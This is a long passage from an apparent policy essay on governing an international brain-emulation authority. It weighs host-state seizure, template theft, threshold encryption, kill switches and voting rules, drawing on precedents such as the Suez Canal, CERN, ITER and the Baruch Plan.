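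In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open science and free software, nearly the opposite of exclusive ownership, provided that people can secure the computers that run emulations. If computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous. Emulation would then also be more likely to destabilise relations between states, because anyone who stole computing time could run emulations. They think there is some reason to expect that people can secure the computers.

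If attackers could get into almost any computer, they could get into the authority's too, even if it kept its work secret. Exclusive ownership makes most sense if ordinary computers are insecure but a few well-guarded ones are not. This may well be realistic, since one site is easier to isolate than hundreds of laboratories. But keeping all the templates at one site would also give thieves a single target.

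An authority could compromise between openness and secrecy by publishing its microscope designs, animal data and software and withholding only human scans and templates. Outsiders could then check whether its methods worked, which Eon Systems made difficult for its own work in March 2026. But anyone who obtained a human scan could use the published software to turn it into a template.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a problem for supporters of an authority, because big international projects tend to be late. If an authority delayed the first human emulation by a decade, computing would be much cheaper by the time the emulation arrived. The delay would help only if governments used the time to prepare.

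### Leaks from partial emulations

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, Benson-Tilsen (2026) objects to the research no matter who owns it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a finished human emulation might be worth the risk, because a person who could think faster and improve their own mind might protect humanity from dangerous AI, but sees the problem in the work that comes before it.

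Researchers will learn to copy some of the brain's parts and processes long before others, so any project close to success must already have put some of the brain's abilities into a computer. AI companies are better equipped to turn these abilities into powerful systems, and would do so without including the rest of the human mind. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects would get stuck in that range.

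The danger increases if researchers use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. Training a model to be useful is much easier than training it to be human in the way that matters. Such a model might behave like a particular person for thirty seconds and then become steadily stranger as its artificial learning rules changed it.

An emulation authority could try to avoid these leaks by running one large project and keeping everything secret until the end. Benson-Tilsen thinks such secrecy is implausible because the work would take many years and methods spread as people change jobs. Joint ownership would probably make secrecy even harder, since every member would send staff and expect to see results.

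Benson-Tilsen's example of a company that would use partial knowledge of the brain is Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. It has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than today's language models. It is setting up a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may be important in how the brain processes information, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Flourish is good evidence that investors will pay for such partial knowledge. It also suggests that much of the danger would exist without an authority, because companies can look for that knowledge themselves.

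A commenter who works on AI safety agreed with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but defended wiring maps. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, where the commenter thinks most learning takes place, so a full map would add little that AI companies could use. It could add much more about the few thousand small, irregular groups of neurons behind innate drives such as the need for company. Laboratories now characterise about ten of these groups a year, and understanding them might help people design AI that cares about others. The commenter also doubted that anyone would police the theory, since basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere. Benson-Tilsen remained wary of publishing a map because it would probably make partial emulation easier.

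Another commenter said that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are improving their models quickly without them. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan to save the world with emulations assumes that brains can do something important that AI cannot. If so, the project would put that ability into a computer before it had emulated a complete human. The reply seems right, but it matters less as AI catches up, and the case for emulating anyone also weakens.

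An authority could reduce the risk by mapping brains first and leaving until last the rules by which neurons learn, which an AI company would probably want most. This would also postpone the most useful results, and members might not wait for them.

### If AI gets there first

The 2026 memo's author expects AGI long before emulation, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The memo cites an estimate by Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. Schons adds that the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The memo's author thinks a human emulation would take about a year or more even with AI far more capable than people, because neurons need months to mature in a dish and researchers would have to test the method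 on mice before they prepared and scanned a human brain.

If capable AI arrived before emulation, it would already be doing the work that copied workers might have done, and far more cheaply. The first country to emulate someone would gain little, so there would be no great race for an authority to prevent. This is the strongest objection to founding one now.

The people whose brains were scanned would still need protection. Whoever held someone's template could run it against that person's wishes, as many times as the computers allowed. Advanced AI might make this possible in a year or two, and even Intelsat took two years to set up, so there is some case for drafting rules early. Governments could, however, protect people from misuse without owning anything jointly. The memo does not address whether emulations would have moral status, and its low estimate of their usefulness does not settle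 that question.

An authority would have the clearest purpose if governments agreed to stop developing advanced AI. The memo's author thinks most of the value of early investment in emulation lies in this scenario, but considers it unlikely. Under such a ban, emulation would be the main alternative to AI, but it could also be used to evade the ban, because a partial emulation trained to be useful would effectively be an AI system. Inspectors would therefore have to visit brain laboratories as well as data centres. That fits the view that inspection should come before any joint laboratory, and a single body could probably oversee both technologies.

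### A minimal charter

Governments that wanted to keep open the option of a joint authority could sign a short agreement that would commit them to little now and to more once human scanning becomes possible. They could take most of the clauses from the earlier projects and proposals.

| Subject | Rule | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | The authority maps animal brains, improves microscopes and publishes the results | CERN |
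| Trigger | Restricted rules begin when any project seeks to image more than one cubic centimetre of one person's brain finely enough to see synapses | The "Responsible Governance Plan" in the European CERN for AI |
| Exclusive activities | Only the authority may scan above that limit, hold human templates or run them | Atomic Development Authority |
| Licensed activities | Others may build partial emulations of human brains under licence and inspection; most animal research needs no licence | Atomic Development Authority |
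| Use by members | Templates stay on the authority's computers, and members receive the results | AI proposals that sell access and keep the model |
| Forbidden uses | No copy may do military, police or intelligence work, and the authority publishes the number running, up to a fixed limit | CERN's ban on military work, for the military part |
| The scanned person | Nobody is scanned without consent, and consent covers how many copies may run and for how long | None among the projects above |
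| Review | Members renegotiate money and votes after ten years, while the restrictions stay in force | Intelsat's interim agreements |

A limit of one cubic centimetre would be about a thousand times the size of the largest human sample densely mapped so far, and less than a thousandth of a brain. It would have to cover all the tissue from one person, no matter which laboratories imaged it. Otherwise, a government could evade the limit by dividing a brain among a hundred hospitals.

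Consent would be difficult to write into law. A person might agree to have a hundred copies run for a year, but by the end of the year the copies would have had different experiences and might not want to stop. The charter would have to settle whose wishes counted. If it gave the copies a right to continue, the authority would need to find computers for them, which would leave less room for anyone else under the fixed limit.

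In practice, the ban on police and military work would bind the authority only while it controlled its own computers, which would be on some government's territory.

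## Seizure by the host state

The host state could take control of an emulation site by force, by law or by compelling the people who run it. Police or soldiers could occupy the buildings. Parliament could nationalise the site, a ministry could use export controls to stop the authority from sending templates or machines abroad, or a court could order the staff to hand over files. Officials could also threaten the few engineers who know how to run the site, without seizing the property.

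The other owners would notice an occupation within hours. An export ban would be harder to recognize as a seizure, because it looks much like ordinary regulation and the authority would still own everything it covered, just as Anthropic still owned the model whose release the United States halted in 2026. The owners might not find out about a threat to an engineer at all, since the engineer might tell nobody.

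### The Suez Canal Company

Egypt used force, law and compulsion when it took over the Suez Canal Company in 1956. The company had foreign owners and called itself "Universal", but its statutes made it legally Egyptian. According to *An International Company in Egypt*, French shareholders first held 56 percent of it and Egypt's viceroy held 44 percent, which the British government later bought.

President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced the nationalisation of the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956 to a crowd of tens of thousands in Alexandria, less than two months after the last British troops had left the canal. According to the Wilson Center, a code word in his speech set his security forces moving. The preamble to the Government of Egypt's *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (1956) cites Egypt's own legislation on joint-stock companies and public concessions.

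When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal company in 1956, it froze the company's assets at home and abroad and required all its officials, employees and labourers to stay at their posts (Jewish Virtual Library, *Nationalization of the Suez Canal*). Nobody could leave "for any reason whatsoever" without permission from the new canal organisation. Anyone who did faced prison and the loss of any bonus, pension or compensation (Government of Egypt, 1956).

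Lawyers disagreed about whether Egypt could legally nationalise the Suez Canal Company. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations argued in *Middle East* that the company had always been Egyptian and that Egypt could nationalise it like any other. Berthold Goldman, a law professor at Dijon, called the nationalisation illegal and objected that Egypt only promised to pay compensation later, in an amount it alone would set. The legal dispute had little effect on who ran the canal. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn but withdrew under international pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

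The two sides signed the main points of a settlement in Rome on 29 April 1958, and final talks followed under World Bank auspices, according to Papers Past's *Suez Canal Shares* (1958). Egypt kept the assets in Egypt and the company kept those outside. Hansard's *Suez Canal compensation agreement* puts the compensation at £E28.3 million, of which £E5.3 million was dues the company had received in London and Paris since the takeover.

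Each side therefore kept roughly what it already held. Egypt had claimed the company's property abroad and did not get it, which is a good reason for an emulation authority to keep copies of its files in more than one country. The compensation is less encouraging, because money can replace the tolls that canal shareholders lost, but no payment from the host would restore the assurance of a template's co-owners that nobody was using it against them.

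A government can also keep joint or foreign property on land that it only rents. Russia leases the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it refused to launch satellites waiting there for OneWeb, a communications company partly owned by the British government, unless Britain gave up its stake and OneWeb guaranteed that no armed forces would use the network. Both refused, and Russia kept the satellites. OneWeb could build more satellites, so it finished its network using rockets from other countries. An authority with a single scanning plant would have no such alternative if the host state seized the plant.

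### What host agreements protect

CERN and ITER have better legal protection than the canal company had, because they are treaty organisations and no host can claim them as its own companies. An AGI company with foreign shareholders, as under open global investment, would be legally closer to the canal company.

Switzerland's agreement with CERN, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), makes CERN's land and buildings inviolable, so no Swiss official may enter without the Director-General's consent. The agreement also makes CERN's property immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) offers similar protection in every state that joins it, and rules out seizure by legislation as well as by courts and officials. It also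 protects documents "in whatever form", which would presumably include a template.

France likewise promises not to requisition or expropriate ITER's property. But the headquarters agreement (*Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008*, Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) contains several exceptions because a fusion reactor needs safety inspectors. It initially provides for five to ten nuclear-safety inspections a year. If inspectors find a fault, they can keep returning without fresh consent until both sides agree that ITER has fixed it. ITER must also obey French law on licensing, nuclear safety and protection against malicious acts, and France may restrict its exports under the safety and peaceful-use clauses of the founding treaty.

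An emulation site would need inspectors too, at least for its handling of human tissue and probably for its treatment of the emulations. A host with powers like France's could withdraw a licence or ban an export while keeping its promise not to expropriate anything.

The staff have weaker protection than the buildings. Swiss police may not arrest the delegates whom member states send to CERN on official business, but ordinary staff have immunity only for what they say and do as part of their work, so the police could hold an engineer on some other charge. Foreign staff are exempt from Swiss national service, and in an international crisis they get the same help as diplomats in returning home. Swiss staff remain liable for military service, apart from a short list of exemptions agreed by CERN and the government. If Switzerland mobilises, the Director-General can only ask it to defer service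 for the rest. ITER's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities* also lets a state refuse its own citizens the exemption from military service. A host with the same rules could lawfully call up an emulation engineer who is its citizen and post him to an army laboratory.

Switzerland also keeps the right to take any useful precaution for its own security. It must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but the agreement sets no test for whether Swiss security is at stake. The 2004 protocol is even looser because it waives the duty to consult when consultation is not practicable. Almost any host state could plausibly argue that a working human emulation affected its security.

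If Switzerland and CERN disagree, either can go to a three-member tribunal, and the president of the International Court of Justice chooses the third member if the first two cannot. ITER's members have only agreed to use consultation, mediation or other procedures "to be agreed", and the United States is not a party to that agreement. Even if a ruling clearly went against a host, the host's own police and courts would have to enforce it on the host's territory. Switzerland could also lawfully leave its agreement with CERN, since either side may end it with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) also lets the government revoke an organisation's immunities if it finds the organisation has abused them.

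According to ITER's *Independence*, the immunities exist to prevent pressure or control by any member or government. They probably do this well in ordinary times. A host that violated them would lose the trust of the other organisations it hosts, and neither Switzerland nor France would gain much from running CERN or ITER alone. But a government that expected a template to give it a decisive lead might accept that loss of trust, so the immunities are weakest when an emulation authority would most need them.

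### Spreading the sites among states

The 1946 consultants assumed that the Atomic Development Authority could never defend a plant against the country around it. Any United Nations guard would be "little more than a token", according to the chapter in Atomic Archive. They relied on strategic balance, spreading jointly owned plants among states so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its territory. The charter would fix the locations of plants and stockpiles, which would be chosen more for security than for cost.

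The consultants also proposed that the authority keep its stockpiles as small as was economical, denature them where it could, and design its plants to pose as little danger as possible. A country that seized plants would need a year or more to turn them into a useful number of bombs, and other governments could use that time to prepare.

The balance would protect countries better than it would protect the authority. In the chapter on the transition, also in Atomic Archive, the consultants expected the United States to respond to a breakdown by taking over the plants on its own soil and preparing for atomic war. Other hosts would presumably do the same, but members without a plant would have nothing to take over. If an emulation authority had twenty members and sites in three of them, the balance would give the other seventeen no direct protection.

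Strategic balance would work best for emulation before anyone had scanned a human brain. A host that seized a plant of expansion microscopes at the start of a scan would have to wait about a year for the scan to finish, about as long as under the 1946 plan, and would then still have to turn the scan into a working model. At the prices in the 2026 memo, a group of rich countries could afford several such plants. If the authority used electron microscopes instead, it could probably afford only one plant, and no other country would have a comparable one.

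A finished template would greatly shorten the delay. The consultants distinguished the knowledge behind the bomb, which people can pass on in speech or writing, from the plants, which take years to build. A rival with the knowledge would still have needed the plants, but a template needs no comparable industry. Anyone with a readable copy and enough computers can start the emulation almost immediately.

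Most of the remaining delay would come from finding enough computers. On the memo's figures, a host with a million AI chips to spare could run 25 to 100 copies, which would do the work of roughly 500 to 2,000 employees. Other governments would probably have time to respond while the host looked for more chips. If better methods meant each copy needed a hundredth as many chips, the same million could run 2,500 to 10,000 copies, and the delay would mostly disappear.

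Differences in computing power also make it harder to maintain a balance between host states. The 1946 authority would have owned all the plants that could make bomb material, so spreading the plants among countries would have spread the ability to make bombs. Emulations can run in any large data centre, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. If the United States and Germany each seized a copy of the same template, the United States could run far more emulations from it.

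Forethought's plan for AGI would split computers equally between the United States and the other founders, but this would not solve the problem of seizure. If the United States seized its half, the eight other founders could match that half only if they all acted together, and the United States would also have its national data centres. An emulation authority could do better by placing most of its machines outside the countries with the most computing power, although those countries might then refuse to join.

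### How long it takes to copy a template

Duplicate sites can stay up to date with each other only if files move between them fast enough. Suppose that a human template takes up 10 petabytes, which is several times the estimate given earlier and leaves some room for a more detailed model. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second would take about 56 hours to copy it. An exabyte of raw scans is a hundred times larger and would take about 231 days.

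| Data | Size | Time over one 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Human template, earlier estimate | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 7–14 hours |
| Human template with more detail | 10 petabytes | 56 hours |
| Raw images of a mouse brain | 1 exabyte | 231 days |
| Raw images of a human brain, with the best compression | 16–22 exabytes | 10–14 years |
| Raw images of a human brain, uncompressed | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 1,300–1,800 years |

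These times assume that the link runs at full speed without a break. The members could not count on having 56 hours after an alarm, because the host could cut the cable within minutes. They would instead have to send each new template to the other sites as soon as it was ready, which would take only a couple of days.

The raw images are much harder to share. Unless the authority copied them to another country during scanning, the host state would hold the only complete set. With the best compression, copying them would take ten to fourteen links running for the whole year of scanning. This may be worth the expense, because a host with the only set could make better templates from it as methods improved, while the other members would have only the templates they already held.

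A host that ended its agreement lawfully would give the other members more time. Two years' notice, as in the Swiss agreement with CERN, would be plenty for moving templates and might be enough for moving raw images over several links. The members could probably move the microscopes too, unless the host banned their export.

A thief could copy a template just as easily. Using a tenth of the link's capacity, which operators might mistake for normal traffic, the thief could send a 10-petabyte template off the site in about 23 days. Someone with access to the storage could also copy it onto about 500 hard disks, which would fit in a van.

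Every duplicate site therefore adds a place from which someone could steal the template. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2 percent chance a year of losing a copy and that the risks are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be 18 percent with one site and 76 percent with seven. The 1946 plan had less of this problem, because a thief who robbed one plutonium store would get only the plutonium held there, whereas a thief who copied the template at one site would have all of it.

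Theft also removes the warning that an armed seizure would give. A government with a duplicate site on its territory might have no reason to send in soldiers if its intelligence service could copy the template unnoticed.

### Dispersed machines and shutdown switches

The authority could divide each emulation among computers in several countries so that no host had a complete one, but the distance between the computers would slow the emulation down. Signals in optical fibre take about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, while neighbouring neurons can affect one another in about a millisecond. If two sites that far apart had to exchange signals after every simulated millisecond, the emulation would run at least five times slower than a living brain. The authority could reduce the slowdown by splitting the model between brain regions that are far apart, because signals between them naturally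 take longer. But members who wanted an emulation to think faster than a person would still have to keep its computers close together.

Another defence is to let the other owners shut the site down from abroad, as with the kill switches in Forethought's plan. A switch that sends a stop command would not work if the host had cut the cable. The machines could instead be designed to stop unless they regularly received new permission from abroad, although an ordinary cable fault would then stop them too. The host would still have the machines and could try to disable the permission check.

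The 2022 dispute over eROSITA, a German X-ray telescope on a Russian spacecraft, resembled a seizure by a host state. Germany put the telescope into safe mode after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the head of Russia's space agency then threatened to restart it without German consent. Russian scientists on the project objected, and Russia did not carry out the threat at the time. Germany could stop its instrument but could not remove it from a spacecraft that Russia controlled. Russia probably needed German expertise to run the telescope safely. A host that seized an emulation site might similarly depend on foreign staff, so their right to go home in a crisis may protect the other owners too.

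Stopping an emulation may also stop a mind, so the authority could design the machines to save the emulation's current state in encrypted form before clearing their memory. If 10,000 machines each saved one terabyte at 5 gigabytes a second, they would all finish in a little over three minutes, which might be soon enough if the alarm went off when soldiers reached the gate. Members could later restart the emulation elsewhere from the saved state if they had a copy or recovered the disks.

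### Threshold keys

Encryption would let the authority keep duplicates in many countries without trusting each of them. The authority would encrypt each stored template with a threshold key, which is split among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to decrypt the template.

The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three a parabola and five a curve of the fourth degree. For a key that needs five of seven holders, a computer chooses a random fourth-degree curve that crosses the vertical axis at the key. Each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any five holders can reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Four holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their four points and crosses the axis at that key. In practice the computer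 uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, but the principle is the same.

With seven governments as holders, a host that seized the site would need four shares besides its own to read the disks. A thief who copied an encrypted template would need five, so the authority could store backups in every member state at much less risk than in the 76 percent example. Any three holders could also block the use of a template by withholding their shares.

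Forethought's plan to split an encrypted AI model among the founders would work in a similar way, if it proves technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Although the United States would hold a majority of the votes, it could not decrypt the model unless at least five other governments agreed.

The protection depends on how independent the holders are. A powerful host might pressure four allies that relied on it for defence or trade, so the authority would have to choose holders that no single government could easily influence. It would also have to keep the shares outside the host's territory, so that the host's police could not take them from embassy staff or the authority's own safes.

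The authority would also need to encrypt the template before anyone copied it. The computers that make the template from a scan must briefly hold it unencrypted, and someone might keep that version. Members could reduce the risk by having engineers from several countries watch the process and by destroying the disks afterwards. But the host would still control the building, the power supply and the cables. It could also make the template again from the raw scans unless the authority had encrypted those too.

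Running an emulation creates the same weakness each time, because the computers have to decrypt the template to use it, which leaves a readable copy in the memory of machines on the host's territory. A host that seized the site during a run could copy that memory without the other holders' help. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory, which would make this harder, but a government with the machines in its own laboratories could spend months trying to break the protection. Programs can also compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this takes so much extra processing that it looks hopeless for an emulation that already needs at least 10,000 chips.

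The authority could limit this exposure by keeping encrypted backups in every member state but running emulations at only two or three sites. It could also run them less often. If it decrypted a template for only one week a year, a host would have to seize the site during that week to get a readable copy. A regular schedule would make the week easy to guess, though, and each new run would need the consent of at least five governments.

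## Vetoes and deadlock

An emulation authority that no government can seize may still fail because its members cannot agree. The threshold key is already a kind of voting rule, since any three of the seven holders can stop the others from reading a template. The authority would also need voting rules for budgets, directors, scans and shutdowns.

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it, so each member has a veto. Under consensus, there is usually no formal vote, and members negotiate until nobody objects strongly enough to block the proposal. A qualified majority is a fixed share of the votes above half, often two-thirds. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, generally because they pay more.

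### The rules at CERN and ITER

Each state has one vote on the CERN Council, and a simple majority of the states present and voting decides most questions. Approving a budget requires two-thirds of the states present and voting. Starting a new programme, setting a new scale of contributions or choosing a director requires two-thirds of all member states. Admitting a new member or amending the convention requires every state's consent.

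Two-thirds of the members voting can be a much smaller number than two-thirds of all members. In a council of 24 states, thirteen delegations make a quorum. If only thirteen attend and all of them vote, nine can pass a budget. Appointing a director would still take sixteen votes, so a state's absence would have the same effect as a vote against.

CERN's members also choose which programmes to join. If a decision needs the approval of two-thirds of all members and directly concerns one programme, two-thirds of the states in that programme must approve it too. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception.

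ITER has more vetoes. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires all seven members to agree on the Director-General, the total budget, the main management structure and any change in how they share the costs. On most other questions, the members seek consensus first and take a weighted vote if they fail. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists the weights from the draft rules that the members negotiated alongside the treaty.

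| | Votes during construction | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 3 | 6 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 each | 3 each |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia | 1 each | 2 each |
| Total | 9 | 20 |
| Votes needed | 6 | 11, from at least four members |

During both construction and operation, Euratom can win a vote with any three partners, and no member can block a decision alone. The other six members can outvote Euratom during construction only if they all agree, while any five are enough during operation.

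Some vetoes remain outside the weighted system. Euratom, as host, must agree to any decision about complying with French safety law. The Council can move work from one member's factories to another's only if the members concerned consent, so a member that is late with its parts can refuse to give up the contract. Extra construction money, up to a tenth of the original estimate, needs a unanimous vote.

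The ITER agreement requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to examine how the organisation is managing its work. The assessor has full access to staff and records and reports only to the Council, which sets the limits of the assessment. But if the assessor recommended replacing the Director-General or reorganising the project's senior management, a single member could block either change.

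### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each member has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all ten members of a body accept it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With twenty members, it is about 36 percent. The table compares unanimity with a two-thirds rule, which requires seven votes out of ten or fourteen out of twenty.

| Chance that each member accepts | Unanimity, 10 members | Unanimity, 20 members | Two-thirds, 10 members | Two-thirds, 20 members |
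|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% | 88% | 91% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% | 17% | 6% |

Unanimity is much harder to maintain over repeated votes. If ten members had to approve a budget unanimously every year, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of passing every budget for a decade would be less than 1 percent. ITER's members avoid this problem by requiring unanimity for the total budget but not for each year's share of it.

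Governments don't decide independently. Allies tend to vote together, which makes unanimity more likely than the table suggests, and diplomats can rewrite a proposal until every government accepts it. But a government that knows all the others want a proposal has a reason to hold out for a payment.

If votes were weighted as Forethought suggests for its AGI project, the United States would have 52 percent and could decide alone under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, it could block any proposal, because the other members would have only 48 percent, but it would need almost 15 more percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders' combined 15 percent would be just enough, and the United States would need fewer of them if countries outside the founding group supported it.

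Forethought's draft treaty may contain a loophole. If companies without votes bought 22 percent of the equity and the treaty counted only voting equity, the American share would rise from 52 percent to two-thirds (52 out of 78), and the United States could make even major decisions alone. Requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree as well, as the proposal's summary does, would close the loophole.

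### Baruch and the Soviet veto

The well-known 1946 dispute over the veto was mainly about punishing violators. The commission's papers (United Nations (1946)) include a Mexican amendment that would have denied every government a veto over the atomic authority's control and inspection work. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, accepted that inspectors and managers could decide these matters by majority, but he insisted on keeping the veto over punishment. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a violator only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment.

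In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch argued for an exception to the veto because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He also argued that no country would give up a winning weapon without more than words to reassure it. In October he announced that the United States would not sign any atomic agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*.

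The American position was less one-sided than it sounds. According to a text in the National Library of New Zealand, the disputed clause would remove a violator's veto protection only after governments had agreed in the treaty which acts were crimes and how to punish them. Any government that objected to the treaty could still refuse to sign it.

In a speech reported by Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Gromyko objected that unanimity among the great powers was the basis of the Security Council's work and that the American plan contradicted the Charter. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home another objection, that the report did not place the control system firmly within the Security Council, and the familiar Soviet demand for a ban on atomic weapons first. A simpler reason to refuse was that the new authority would decide by majority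 and the United States clearly had the majority, as Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the vote also supported Gromyko's case for keeping the veto, because it showed that his government could expect to lose such votes by about ten to two. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that the commission postponed the question of punishment indefinitely in July 1947.

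Several people at the time thought Baruch was wrong to focus on the veto. When he resigned, Time's *Atomic Diplomacy* reported that Secretary of State Byrnes did not consider the veto all-important. In U.S. State Department records, Acheson described Baruch's team as trapped in a "cul-de-sac", because no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a country. Time's *The Inflexibles* argued that a government immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to be punished for it. An unnamed speaker in Papers Past's *Atomic Power* expected that discovering a secret bomb plant would start a war at once, leaving very little time to gather a coalition.

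The critics were probably right about the great powers. A legal right to punish the Soviet Union would not have given anyone the means to do it, and the commission's report already said that a grave violation might justify self-defence. The clause could have made more difference to a small country with a powerful protector. Dropping the clause would probably not have won over Stalin, who, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

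An emulation authority could ask for less than Baruch did. It could bar an accused member from voting on its own case and let the others cut that member off from new results. The authority could do this without the violator's cooperation, unless the violator was also the host.

### Cadarache or Rokkasho

ITER's founders deadlocked before they had a council to vote in. By December 2003 the negotiators were split between two sites for the reactor, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. No party had to accept a result it disliked, because none had yet signed the treaty.

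They settled the dispute in Moscow on 28 June 2005. The reactor went to Cadarache, and in return, according to the European Commission, Euratom agreed to several concessions to Japan:

- Euratom and Japan would each contribute €339 million to joint fusion research in Japan.
- Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General.
- Japanese suppliers would take over part of Euratom's work, worth about 10 percent of the construction costs.
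- Japan could have more of the staff than its own 10 percent contribution would justify.

Japanese industry could therefore expect to build roughly twice as much of the reactor as Japan was paying for. The bargain ended an eighteen-month stand-off, but it also let nationality influence who would run ITER and which factories would supply it.

Members of an emulation authority could settle a dispute over where to build the scanning plant by giving the losing country the main computing centre or a larger share of the microscope contracts. But such compensation would probably not satisfy a government that thought scanning people was wrong, or one that expected a template to give the host a decisive lead.

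### What a veto protects

The case for majority voting depends on most proposals being good. Suppose the authority is about to run thousands of copies of a faulty template, and each of ten governments has an independent 70 percent chance of missing the fault. A simple majority would approve the run 85 percent of the time, and a two-thirds majority 65 percent. If every government had a veto, the run would go ahead only 3 percent of the time.

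The calculation somewhat overstates how much protection a veto gives, because governments that all rely on the same briefing from the director will tend to make the same mistake. A veto protects better if each member has its own experts who can examine the template's test results.

A country may also refuse to join without a veto. In an authority made up mostly of American allies, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. The United States might worry just as much about a larger body in which it had one vote among fifty. An authority that refused both of them a veto could make decisions more easily, but neither might join, and it would then be unlikely to prevent a race. A country that joined without a veto might also leave once it began losing votes.

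Members do not all need a veto over every decision. The Soviet Union accepted majority decisions on inspection, and the United States accepted limits on its voting power in Intelsat. Governments seem more willing to give up a veto when they know in advance which questions a majority can decide.

### When the members decide nothing

A veto favours caution only if the project stops when the members cannot agree. Otherwise it protects whatever is already happening.

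ITER's treaty gives each member unusual power to limit the project by withholding its vote. The treaty's 35-year term began in 2007, and the members must normally spend the last five years shutting the reactor down. They can extend the term by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous vote at least six years before it expires. That makes the deadline 2036, three years before the reactor is due to start running on deuterium and tritium. A single member could therefore leave the reactor with little or no time for its most important experiments.

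CERN's convention has no end date. The laboratory continues until its members agree to dissolve it or fewer than five remain, so it would stay open if they deadlocked over its future.

The same number of votes could stop emulations or keep them running, depending on what happens when the governments fail to reach a decision. Suppose seven governments oversee a group of emulations and any decision takes five votes. If the computers need the governments' permission every month to continue, any three governments can stop the emulations by withholding their votes. But if the computers run until the governments order them to stop, any three can keep the emulations going. An operator that wanted to continue would then need only three governments that supported it or were undecided.

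Threshold keys do not solve this, because they have no effect once a run has begun. The number of key holders needed to decrypt the template also has to match the number of votes needed to approve a run. If four of the seven governments could lawfully approve a run but decryption took five, the three that lost the vote could still prevent it.

Shared kill switches like those in Forethought's plan could cause unnecessary shutdowns. If each of nine founders could use them alone, and each had a 3 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or to gain leverage, the chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown would be 24 percent a year. That risk might be tolerable for an AI system that the operators can restart the next day, but it is harder to accept if each shutdown suspends thousands of minds.

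### Suspending a mind

If the authority saved an emulation and stopped running it, the emulation would presumably notice nothing until someone restarted it. It might still lose a great deal, because its friends would have grown older and its work might be obsolete. A person who agreed to a year as an emulation also might not have agreed to spend ten more in storage. If the owners never reached a decision, suspension would differ from deletion only in that the files would still exist.

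Letting emulations keep running during a dispute can also harm them. For emulations running at five times human speed, a dispute as long as ITER's eighteen-month stand-off would last seven and a half years. They might spend that time on work that some owners never approved, under an operator nobody could overrule.

The authority could slow the emulations instead of stopping them. At a tenth of human speed, eighteen months would feel like less than two months. The operator would get little work out of them, and they would have more time to ask for help if something was wrong. But slowing an emulation would not make it safe if it was already suffering or helping someone break the rules, so the authority would still need a way to suspend it at once.

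Before scanning anyone, the authority could ask which of these the person would prefer if the owners were deadlocked. The answer should not be final, because copies may change their minds. The backups abroad that protect against seizure should include suspended emulations, so that a government could not make a temporary stop permanent by destroying a single archive.

### Different rules for different decisions

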